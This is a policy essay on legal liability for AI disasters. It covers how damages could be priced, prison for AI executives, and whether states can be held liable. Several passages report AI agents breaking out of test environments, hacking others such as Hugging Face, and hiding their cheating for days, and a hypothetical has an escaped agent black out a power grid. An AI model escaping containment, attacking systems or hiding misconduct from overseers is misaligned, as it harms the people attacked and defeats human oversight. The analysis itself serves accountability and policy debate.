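Anthropic could owe a total of $2.7 billion for much less alarming behaviour, if each of its models' three break-ins did $1 million of harm and met only two conditions. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and found no evidence that they were pursuing goals of their own. Both companies had loosened their models' safeguards for testing, so charges this large might also discourage testing, unless the law charged less for accidents during tests than for accidents after release.

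### Who sets the price

The expected cost of a $100 trillion disaster is $100 million if its chance is 1 in a million, and $1 trillion if its chance is 1 in 100. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by at least that much, so a charge based on them could be trivial or impossible to pay.

Weil suggests that testers could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to try. Adding up the expected harm from each would give a minimum figure for *N*. He argues that regulators also need such estimates, at least implicitly, and have to make them before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury would know how the system had failed.

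Weil also expects juries' mistakes to matter little as long as they aren't biased in one direction. That holds only if companies can pay the awards. If half of juries set the charge at $10 billion and half at $1 trillion, the average charge is $505 billion, but a company with $500 billion at stake would pay only $255 billion on average.

Hanson answers that people who disagree about the risk could still agree on a rule and then argue over *M* and *F*. But choosing those numbers means deciding how much a near miss matters, which brings back much of the same disagreement. Trout's survey would at least combine many opinions, but it rewards honesty, and honest experts can all be wrong.

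A government racing another country would have its own reason to keep the fee low. If an American agency counted only the 26% of a $100 trillion loss that might fall on the United States, a $10 billion fee would drop to $2.6 billion. The agency could cut the fee further if it feared that China was catching up. Most of the experts in Trout's survey would be independent, which offers some protection, but the agency would still choose the questions and estimate the damage from each disaster.

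Weil suggests that the United States and China could agree to enforce each other's court judgments, though he doubts that this is feasible. His scheme has an advantage over Trout's in that juries are not competing in the AI race, but Congress could cap their awards, as it capped liability for nuclear accidents.

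## Personal and criminal liability for AI executives

The remedies discussed so far all require someone to pay money, so they weaken when that person or company cannot pay. A person with no assets can still serve a prison sentence, and some American senators now want AI executives to face that threat.

### Why prison can work where fines don't

In Shavell's 1985 theory, fines are the better punishment wherever they deter people, because they cost little to collect, while prisons are expensive and stop people from working. But a fine can't deter someone who couldn't pay it, so the case for prison is strongest when the harm is far larger than the offender's assets, especially if she would gain a lot from the offence and might well get away with it. An executive who rushes out an unsafe AI system meets these conditions.

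In 1993 Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky found that the state should sometimes punish employees even when their company already pays for the harm it does, because the harshest penalty a company can impose on an employee is dismissal. Suppose an engineer will earn a $2 million bonus if he skips a test and finishes a model on time, and a rival would hire him the week after he was fired. The threat of prosecution can deter him even if his employer can't, however much it stands to lose.

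Prison can also punish people who have no assets to lose in a damages award. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board can't directly hold its shares, so they might lose very little if a judgment bankrupted the company.

But prison time is limited too. A court can't make a 50-year-old serve much more than 30 years, whether her company killed a hundred people or a million. And when disasters are rare, even a long sentence adds little to the time an executive can expect to serve. In the earlier example, full care cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%. Suppose the chief executive has a 50% chance of serving 20 years if a disaster happens. Skipping full care then adds about 55 days to her expected time in prison.

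### How companies undo personal fines

Some economists argue that it makes no difference whether the state fines a company or its employee. Suppose the fine for an accident is $1 million, and a $50,000 precaution would make an accident 10 percentage points less likely. If the state fines the company, the precaution reduces the company's expected fine by $100,000, so it makes sure the employee takes it. If the state fines the employee, he demands a higher salary for bearing the risk, so the company still saves money by having him take the precaution. The company and the employee can offset any split of the fine by adjusting his pay, a result economists call the equivalence principle.

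The principle fails if the employee can't pay. If he has only $200,000, the state collects $200,000 after an accident, so the precaution saves the pair $20,000 and they skip it. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows that the company takes less care as the employee's share of the fine rises. The company doesn't have to ensure that the employee can pay, and it gains when he can't. Pommey concludes that the regulator should fine only the company, at least when the company has most of the bargaining power. A sought-after AI researcher may have more bargaining power than his employer, in which case the full fine can produce too much care.

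If it's the company that can't pay, fining rich executives does add something, just as making controlling shareholders liable would.

In practice, executives rarely pay out of their own pockets. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company reimburse its officers for fines, settlements and legal costs in lawsuits brought by outsiders if they acted in good faith. In criminal cases, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think they were breaking the law. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can cover costs the company is not allowed to reimburse, though policies usually exclude proven fraud. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in about 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had personally paid damages.

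The law can stop companies from paying some of the penalties imposed on their staff. American anti-bribery law bars companies from paying the fines of convicted employees, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff.

A company can pay an executive to risk prison, though it can't serve the sentence for her. If she would accept ten years in prison for $1 billion, and a reckless plan carries a 1% chance of conviction, an extra $10 million in pay would cover the risk. A company competing for a $500 billion prize could easily pay that. Many people wouldn't accept ten years in prison for any amount of money, though, and founders who control their companies would be setting their own pay for the risk.

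### What happened when the law punished bosses

Under American food and drug law, courts can convict an executive without proof that she knew about the offence. This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, dates from 1943, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, whose company in Buffalo had shipped mislabelled and adulterated drugs.

In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had been fined $250. He ran a company with 36,000 employees and had delegated the cleaning, but the Court held that executives are guilty if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to, unless they were powerless to do so.

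In 2010, eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company owned by Austin DeCoster, caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people. DeCoster and his son Peter pleaded guilty to misdemeanours but said they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. Each received three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, with one judge dissenting on the grounds that prison required proof of a guilty mind. Prosecutors use the responsible corporate officer doctrine so rarely that its effect on food safety is unknown.

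Don Blankenship ran Massey Energy when an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety rules, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of felony charges, including lying to investors about safety. He served a year in prison and paid a $250,000 fine. Before the trial, a Delaware court ordered the company that bought Massey to keep paying his legal bills.

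American coal mines had 48 deaths in 2010, 12 in 2015, 8 in 2016, when former Massey Energy chief executive Don Blankenship went to prison, and 15 in 2017. Most of the fall came before his conviction, while inspectors were getting tougher and mines were closing. The later numbers are too small to show whether his sentence deterred anyone.

South Korea provides the best test. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022. When a worker dies because management neglected its safety duties, the responsible executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about $700,000. The Act at first covered only workplaces with 50 or more workers and large construction projects. In January 2024 it was extended to workplaces with as few as five. The labour ministry's counts of deaths in workplace accidents are:

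| Year | Larger workplaces, covered from 2022 | Smaller workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 |

Deaths hardly changed where the law applied, but fell by almost a fifth at smaller workplaces it did not yet cover. These are counts, not rates, and a slump in construction probably explains part of the fall, but it's hard to find a deterrent effect in them.

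One reason may be that prison was still unlikely. The research service of South Korea's parliament found in 2025 that investigations dragged on and that courts had suspended about 86% of the sentences, compared with about 37% in ordinary criminal cases. The threat may be growing, since in September 2025 a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years in prison over a fire that killed 23 workers.

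Britain's Senior Managers Regime relies mostly on fines and bans. Since 2016 each senior banker has had a document listing her responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can punish her if it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. After TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 locked customers out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

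In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, though they were answering their own regulator. Under a separate law, a reckless decision that makes a bank fail can carry up to seven years in prison. Nobody has gone to prison under that law, so it has barely been tested.

### Could prosecutors charge an AI company's executives now?

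AI executives are probably not criminally liable for the agent attacks of 2026, because the main American hacking law requires intent and the companies hadn't told their agents to hack anyone. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to its maker (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

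Others see more room for criminal liability. Paul Ohm told senators that the reports on OpenAI's agents "would read like a criminal indictment" if they said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent." Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, who thinks only the first company whose agents escaped could plead ignorance, because a developer knows that agents can escape once it has happened three or four times.

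Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Tucker that the question is a bit like asking whether the owner of a tiger locked its cage. But knowing that a tiger could escape is different from knowing that it will, so Kajunju's argument supports a charge of recklessness better than one of intentional hacking.

Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make convictions easier, because its "should have known" standard for developers covers criminal charges as well as lawsuits. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could all bring charges, including for attempt and conspiracy, 葉 reports. According to Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would force developers to "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time." Since a company can't go to prison, prosecutors would have to show what a particular executive did or should have known.

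*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm wants liability regardless of fault when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability crimes for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks. Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, worries that an agent could hire people online to carry out parts of a crime that none of them understood, leaving nobody with a guilty mind.

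Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has called for executives and board members to be personally liable for the most dangerous systems, and criminally liable in the worst cases.

Narrower bills address harm to particular people. The GUARD Act would make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer children AI companions that produce or solicit sexual content, according to *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Sen. Blumenthal's office. A Florida proposal described by Forkast would apply the state's aiding and abetting law to anyone who owns, controls, distributes or profits from an AI system that helps someone commit a crime. Read literally, that could include shareholders who did not know about the system.

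### Offences that don't wait for a disaster

Most of these crimes require somebody to have suffered harm, so, like damages, they can't deter an extinction-level event, because nobody would be left to prosecute it. A legislature can instead punish people for taking a forbidden risk or for lying about one. Under drink-driving laws, for example, a driver can go to jail without having hit anybody.

Early punishment is also more likely. Suppose skipping a required safety test carries three years in prison, and a chief executive who skips one has a 20% chance of conviction. Her expected sentence is about seven months, four times the 55 days she faced when prosecutors had to wait for a disaster, even though the maximum sentence is much shorter. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

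There is also some evidence that penalties deter drink-driving. Benjamin Hansen compared drivers in Washington State whose breath tests fell just above and just below the legal limit. Those just above it, who faced the penalties, were up to 17% less likely to be caught drink-driving again. In 1993 a British appeals court held that the Science Museum had broken safety law by exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from its cooling towers, although there was no proof that anyone had caught it.

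Several bills in Congress would apply before any harm occurs, but the penalties reported so far are mostly fines on companies. A bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to take part in government testing, and would fine them $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* from Rep. Lieu's office.

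Three months of fines would come to $90 million under the first bill and at most $1.8 billion under the second. In the earlier race, taking full care cost a company $50 billion by lowering its chance of winning. A company that compared these amounts would pay the fines and keep going. That would be much harder if each day of defiance also exposed its chief executive to prison.

A regulator that can stop the company is stronger still. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new office in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Even then, someone has to be held responsible if a company releases a model anyway or trains one in secret.

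### Punishing false safety statements

Regulators depend on what companies tell them, so lying may be the most important offence. Knowingly making a material false statement to the American government is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. Once the law requires AI companies to report their safety tests to an agency, an executive who fakes a result could be prosecuted under that existing law. Staying silent is much safer for her unless the law also specifies what she has to report.

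California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company pays the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Other governments are watching how California applies the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to matter well beyond its borders.

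An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by making developers certify their safety compliance under penalty of perjury. Start-up founders and investors complained that engineers could go to jail for honest mistakes. This was exaggerated, since perjury requires a person to state something she knows is false, but it was politically effective, and the bill's sponsor removed the perjury provision in August 2024. The governor then vetoed the amended bill.

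Executives can receive long sentences when prosecutors prove that they lied. Stewart Parnell ran Peanut Corporation of America, which shipped products he knew had tested positive for salmonella and faked laboratory certificates for others. Nine people died, and in 2015 he was sentenced to 28 years in prison. The DeCosters, who said they hadn't known their products were contaminated, were sentenced to three months.

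It is hard to prove that an executive's statements were false or misleading. Blankenship's jury acquitted him of misleading investors, and another jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth in 2005, in the first prosecution of a chief executive under a law that makes executives certify their company's accounts. An AI company's statement that catastrophic risk is "low" would be even harder to disprove, since experts' estimates of that risk differ by a factor of thousands. Legislators would do better to make executives certify plain facts, such as which tests the company ran, what the results were, and how many times its AI agents escaped containment.

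### Who would go to prison

Prosecutors often convict people below the chief executive. A Massey superintendent was sentenced to 21 months in prison over Upper Big Branch, and the mine's security chief got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy records. Both spent longer in prison than Blankenship. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect and cheat on emissions tests, and an American court sentenced one of its engineers, James Liang, to 40 months. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, stayed in Germany, which doesn't extradite its citizens to the United States.

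Executives could also arrange for someone else to take the blame. Many large Korean companies appointed chief safety officers as the Act approached, and critics suspect that some did so to protect the owners. Britain's written lists of responsibilities make this harder, provided that the chief executive's list includes the decision to train or release a model. The lists can also protect a junior engineer, because they record that the decision wasn't hers.

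### Silence

The threat of prison, like the threat of very large damages, might keep people from reporting problems. Senator Andy Kim worried at the September hearing that many agent incidents may never become public. A general counsel who feared prosecution might have advised Anthropic against the review that uncovered its three break-ins.

Managers may not want to know about misconduct by their AI agents. Chris Painter of METR testified that OpenAI's agents had spent days hiding their cheating, so an executive who asked no questions could honestly say nobody had told her about it.

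American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a NASA database can usually avoid a penalty for it. An AI law could similarly promise not to prosecute incidents that a company reports within a few days, while making it a crime to hide incidents or stop looking for them. It could also protect employees who go to the regulator themselves. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

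Such a promise shouldn't cover every offence. If a company could always escape punishment by reporting what it did, the threat of punishment would no longer make anyone careful. Limiting the promise to incidents that happened despite the required precautions would avoid most of this problem.

### People who leave, and people who don't care

Careful people may be the first to refuse jobs that carry a risk of prison. If the most cautious tenth of AI executives resign, their replacements will probably be more confident, a selection effect similar to the unilateralist's curse. High pay makes a mass departure unlikely, and a law that covered five or six top jobs at each company would not affect ordinary researchers. The risk of departures is greater among safety staff, who might prefer a job in which nobody could blame them for a disaster they had warned about. Documents showing that they gave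 the warning should be a complete defence.

The founders who worry people most may be the hardest to deter. A founder who expects superintelligence to bring either death or enormous wealth within a few years won't be very afraid of a trial six years away. She may also hope for a pardon from a grateful president. In March 2025 Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of lying to investors. Presidents can't pardon state crimes, which is a good reason for states to keep their own criminal laws.

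A quicker penalty might matter more to such a founder than a longer one. If a regulator could remove her from the company within weeks of a false report or a forbidden training run, she would immediately lose the race, and someone else would decide what to build next.

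## Whether states can be held liable for AI harm

A regulator could remove a reckless founder from her company, but nobody has that power over a government that runs its own AI project. Victims would also find it hard to sue, because sovereign immunity prevents courts from hearing a case against a state without its consent. There are exceptions, but each state writes the ones that its own courts apply.

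### Suing a government at home

The United States consented to most accident lawsuits in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. A pedestrian hit by a careless postal driver can sue the government much as she would sue a private employer. The Act doesn't allow strict liability or punitive damages, so the extra damages Weil proposes for near misses could not apply to a federal AI project.

The Act also keeps the government immune for policy choices under the discretionary function exception. The exception protects an official's decision, even if she abused her discretion, as long as no law or regulation dictated what she had to do and the decision involved weighing policy concerns, such as safety against cost.

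Suppose a federal AI project skips a containment test and its system does $10 billion of damage. The victims have a case if a regulation required the test. But if the director was free to skip it and did so to stay ahead of China, the government probably owes nothing under the discretionary function exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act. The exception therefore protects the decisions that matter most in a race, such as how fast to go and how much risk to accept.

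In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 plaintiffs blamed cancers among people living downwind of the Nevada test site on fallout from atomic tests. In 1984 a federal judge decided 24 of the claims and held the government liable in ten, because officials had not properly warned residents or measured their exposure. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1987, holding that the officials' decisions about warnings and monitoring were policy choices, over which the government could not be sued. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

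In 1990, nearly 40 years after the first Nevada nuclear tests, Congress offered $50,000 each to people who had lived downwind and developed certain cancers. That is 0.5% of the $10 million that agencies now use as the value of a life. Congress doubled the sum in 2025.

Even when victims win, the money usually comes from a permanent Treasury fund, so the officials who took the risk don't lose any of their agency's budget.

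### Companies that work for the state

Victims who can't sue the government might try to sue the company that built the government's system. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay him $725,000.

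In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created a contractor defence. A company isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, lawsuits against suppliers could let juries second-guess the government's policy choices.

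An AI company would have trouble meeting the first condition when the claim concerns a model's behaviour. Engineers find out what a model does by testing it after training, so no official can approve precise specifications of its behaviour beforehand. But officials could approve the containment plan and the training schedule, so the company might be able to use the defence if the plan turned out to be too weak.

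In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court confined the defence to conduct that the government had ordered or authorised. Fluor, a military contractor in Afghanistan, had employed a man who blew himself up at an American base, killing 5 people and wounding 17. An injured soldier sued, alleging that Fluor had supervised the bomber badly. The Court let the case continue, by six votes to three, because Fluor had allegedly gone against the military's instructions. An AI company working for the military would probably also be open to lawsuits if it ignored the security rules in its contract.

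Congress could change that. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already protected companies that worked on atomic tests. A 1984 law made the government the only defendant in those cases, and *Allen* then left the government immune, so victims could recover from neither the companies nor the government. Companies that joined a national AI project would have good reason to ask for the same protection.

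### Suing a foreign state

An AI disaster could easily cross a border. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries that happen abroad, so foreigners harmed in their own countries by a US government AI system would have to sue in their own courts. Those courts would apply their own rules on the immunity of foreign states.

The American rules are in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and two of its exceptions to immunity could matter for AI. One covers commercial activity, meaning the kind of thing a private trader does, whatever the state's purpose. Buying boots is commercial even if they are for an army. The other covers wrongful acts that cause injury or property damage in the United States, but it excludes policy choices, as the domestic law does.

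American courts read the second exception narrowly and require the whole wrong to take place in the United States. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia's government had infected his computer with spyware, because the attackers had worked from abroad. Suits over most attacks by AI agents would fail the same test. In 2024, by contrast, England's Court of Appeal let two dissidents sue Bahrain over spyware on laptops they had used in Britain.

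Missouri has gone further than most in trying to make a foreign state pay for a catastrophe. In April 2020 it sued China over the coronavirus pandemic, claiming among other things that China had carried on an abnormally dangerous activity, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit*. Victims of an AI disaster would want to make a similar claim. A judge dismissed the whole case, and an appeals court revived only the allegation that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, which it treated as commercial activity.

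China didn't appear in court, so Missouri won by default in March 2025. The judge accepted an estimate that the state had lost or would lose more than $8 billion in tax revenue and tripled that to more than $24 billion under competition law. He also added interest at 3.91% (Salina Post, 2025), or nearly $1 billion a year. Mississippi won a similar judgment of more than $25 billion that November.

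Missouri has not reported collecting any of the money. It can seize property only from the defendants it sued, and only if they used that property for the commercial activity in the case. Mississippi's lawyers pointed out that China owns $768.6 billion of American government bonds. But the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) notes that the states would have to show that China used those bonds to hoard masks.

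In August 2026 the Hubei provincial government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hired an American law firm and asked the Missouri court to cancel the judgment, according to The Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026). Missouri replied that they were too late. The Academy, the city of Wuhan and its virology institute have also sued Missouri for defamation. Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court has started hearing the case, in which they reportedly seek about $53 billion.

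The Wuhan plaintiffs will probably find it just as hard to collect. But if an American court let Missouri seize China's bonds, China could refuse to protect American property in return. China's immunity law has a reciprocity clause for this purpose, and the Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit* warns that the response could extend beyond Missouri's own property.

### When international law blames a state

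Governments can also make claims against each other under international law. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001).

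Whether an AI agent's conduct is attributable to the state depends mostly on who runs it:

| Who runs the agent | Is its conduct the state's? |
|---|---|
| The armed forces or another part of the government | Yes, even if they exceed their orders |
| A company using official powers that the law gives it | Yes, while it uses those powers |
| A company following the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Yes, for that operation |
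| A company that the state merely owns or funds | Usually not |
| A company whose conduct the state later adopts as its own | Yes, as far as the state adopts it |

A state shouldn't be able to escape liability by blaming its own AI system, though some lawyers worry that it could. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) both conclude that what an army's AI system does counts as the army's conduct, whether or not a person chose the particular action. The second paper adds that a state could keep complete records of who authorised the system without showing any of them to its parliament or public.

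Governments can avoid much of their liability by working through companies. In the 1980s the United States funded, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 1986 that the United States was responsible for its own actions but not for the contras' abuses, because it did not have "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. A government that gave a private laboratory money and computing power, and even helped plan its work, might escape responsibility in the same way.

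The rule fits runaway AI especially badly because it excludes conduct that has escaped the state's control. If a private laboratory's agent broke out of its test environment, the state behind the laboratory could argue that neither the state nor the laboratory had been controlling the agent.

### Failing to supervise

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to supervise a private company. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The farmers had little hope in either country's courts, so in 1935 the two governments agreed to arbitrate. Canada accepted responsibility and paid $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the tribunal later awarded another $78,000. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state has the right to let its territory be used to cause serious damage by fumes in another country,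 and it set limits on the smelter's emissions.

The ICJ applied similar reasoning to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It said that states must use due diligence, which Foster (2025) describes as doing their utmost to limit climate change. A state may be responsible if it doesn't regulate private emitters. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, other states have to prove that this failure caused a particular harm only if they want reparation. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, explains that states owe the duty to all states, so even a country that had suffered no damage could complain. The opinion was unanimous, but it isn't binding.

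*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this kind of duty to AI. It uses human rights cases to argue that a state must address any threat to life abroad that comes from its own territory, including threats from companies developing AI there. No international court has ruled on this, but extending the duty from fumes to AI agents seems like a small step.

Due diligence is a version of negligence, so it too gives a careful government no legal reason to ask whether its laboratories should build the system at all. Under the 2001 articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs, so a state that took a terrible risk may have broken no rule if the event never happened.

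### What states have paid

The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a state strictly liable for any damage on the ground caused by a satellite that it launches or that a company launches from its territory. The state must pay even if no one was careless, and the treaty sets no limit on the amount.

In January 1978 a Soviet satellite called Cosmos 954 broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris from its reactor. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed C$6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million without admitting liability. Canada recovered only about a fifth of what it had spent, even though the satellite's ownership was undisputed and the 1972 Space Liability Convention supported Canada's claim. Under the convention, a claims commission can rule on a dispute, but its ruling is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound.

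Chernobyl did far more damage eight years later, and no country brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Fallout led Britain to restrict sheep sales on thousands of farms, some of them until 2012. The Soviet Union hadn't joined the treaties on nuclear liability, and governments with reactors of their own may not have wanted to set a precedent. More than 40 countries, including some that had suffered from the fallout, later helped pay for a new shelter over the ruined reactor, at a total cost of about €1.5 billion.

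Governments with their own AI projects would have the same reason not to press a claim.

### A blackout caused by a state-backed laboratory

Suppose a Chinese company gets most of its money and computing power from the Chinese government. One of its AI agents escapes during a test, breaks into the American power grid and leaves 50 million people without electricity for a week. The damage is $100 billion.

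American investigators would first have to trace the agent, which might have been running on rented computers in several countries. The best evidence would be the laboratory's own records, which China could keep secret. Even with proof, government funding alone wouldn't make the attack China's act, but it would be China's act if the army ran the laboratory or Chinese officials had ordered the attack.

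The United States would therefore do better to argue that China had supervised the laboratory carelessly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no government could claim not to know that agents could escape. But there is no agreed standard for containing them, and China could point out that the United States hadn't prevented that escape. China might also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. The 2001 articles rule out that defense if the state's conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk.

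Finding a court would be harder still. The agent attacked from abroad, and sabotaging a power grid isn't commerce, so China would probably be immune in American courts. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states consent. China doesn't accept its general jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s because of the Nicaragua case.

The victims might be able to sue the company, which has immunity only if the Chinese state directly owns most of it. But the company couldn't pay $100 billion, and a Chinese court would probably have to enforce the judgment. If the government held some of the shares, limited liability would protect it like any other shareholder. So a state that puts its AI work in a company can have both immunity and limited losses.

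If the United States somehow won, international law would entitle it to full reparation, which would mean $100 billion in compensation and perhaps a formal apology. It couldn't get punitive damages. If China refused to pay, American courts could let victims seize only property that China had used in the attack, which might amount to a few servers.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of proving where the agent came from, a 50% chance of showing that China was careless, and a 5% chance that China accepts a tribunal. If China then pays half of the claim, as the Soviet Union did, the expected payment is about $625 million, or 0.6% of the damage.

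Such a small share would hardly affect a government's choices. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion worldwide disaster, a government that counted only the 26% of the harm that fell on its own country spent $0.2 billion on care. If it also expected to pay for 0.6% of the harm abroad, it would spend about $0.3 billion, while full care costs $6.9 billion.

Chinese victims of an American AI agent would also be unlikely to recover damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act wouldn't cover them, China's immunity law requires the wrongful act to take place in China, and most American government property there would be immune from seizure.

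### Sanctions and retaliation

States are therefore close to judgment-proof abroad because nobody can force them to pay, even though they have plenty of money. The usual reply is that governments fear sanctions and retaliation much more than courts.

Sanctions have sometimes helped make states pay for harm. Libyan agents bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people. After years of sanctions, Libya agreed in 2003 to pay up to $10 million for each victim, mostly in stages as other countries lifted the sanctions. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, because the UN Security Council took a share of its oil revenue for three decades. Victims of Iranian terrorism collected about $1.75 billion from Iran's central bank after the American government froze its assets and Congress passed a law to help the victims.

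All three countries were much weaker than those that made them pay. The United States and China lead the race to self-improving AI, and either could veto a Security Council resolution. They also trade so much with each other that severe sanctions would hurt both. Britain or Japan would probably not impose harsh sanctions on the United States over an accident.

Russia is a better test because it is a strong state with a veto on the UN Security Council. Its hackers cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 and attacked the grid again a year later. In 2020 the European Union sanctioned the military unit responsible, and American prosecutors charged six of its officers. The unit attacked the grid again in 2022. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves within days of its invasion that February, but the war continued.

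Still, sanctions could add more to a government's caution than any court could. Suppose the government that counted 26% of the harm expected a 60% chance of sanctions that would cost it $200 billion. It would then have $380 billion at stake and spend $2.1 billion on care, ten times as much as before but less than a third of what it should spend. The cost of sanctions also doesn't rise in proportion to the harm, so they would do relatively little to prevent the largest disasters.

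Retaliation is a stronger threat against a deliberate attack. International law lets an injured state take countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade treaty, until the other state makes amends. Countermeasures must be proportionate and can't involve force. If an attack on the grid killed many people, the injured state might call it an armed attack and claim the right to respond with force.

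The threat of retaliation deters accidents less effectively than deliberate attacks. A government can decide not to attack its rival's grid, but it can't be sure that its AI system won't. Fear of retaliation would give it a reason to test the system more carefully, but also a reason to deny an accident afterwards, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk. If the victim mistook an accidental blackout for an attack, its retaliation could start a war.

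A treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention might do better, since it would make a state strictly liable for any AI system developed on its territory, including private companies' systems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, outlines a global compensation scheme for AI, but says rivalry between states works against the cooperation it would need. An AI agent is also much harder to trace than a satellite. To avoid Missouri's problem, the treaty would have to require each state to deposit money in another country before its laboratories trained a dangerous system. Neither the United States nor China has proposed such a treaty.
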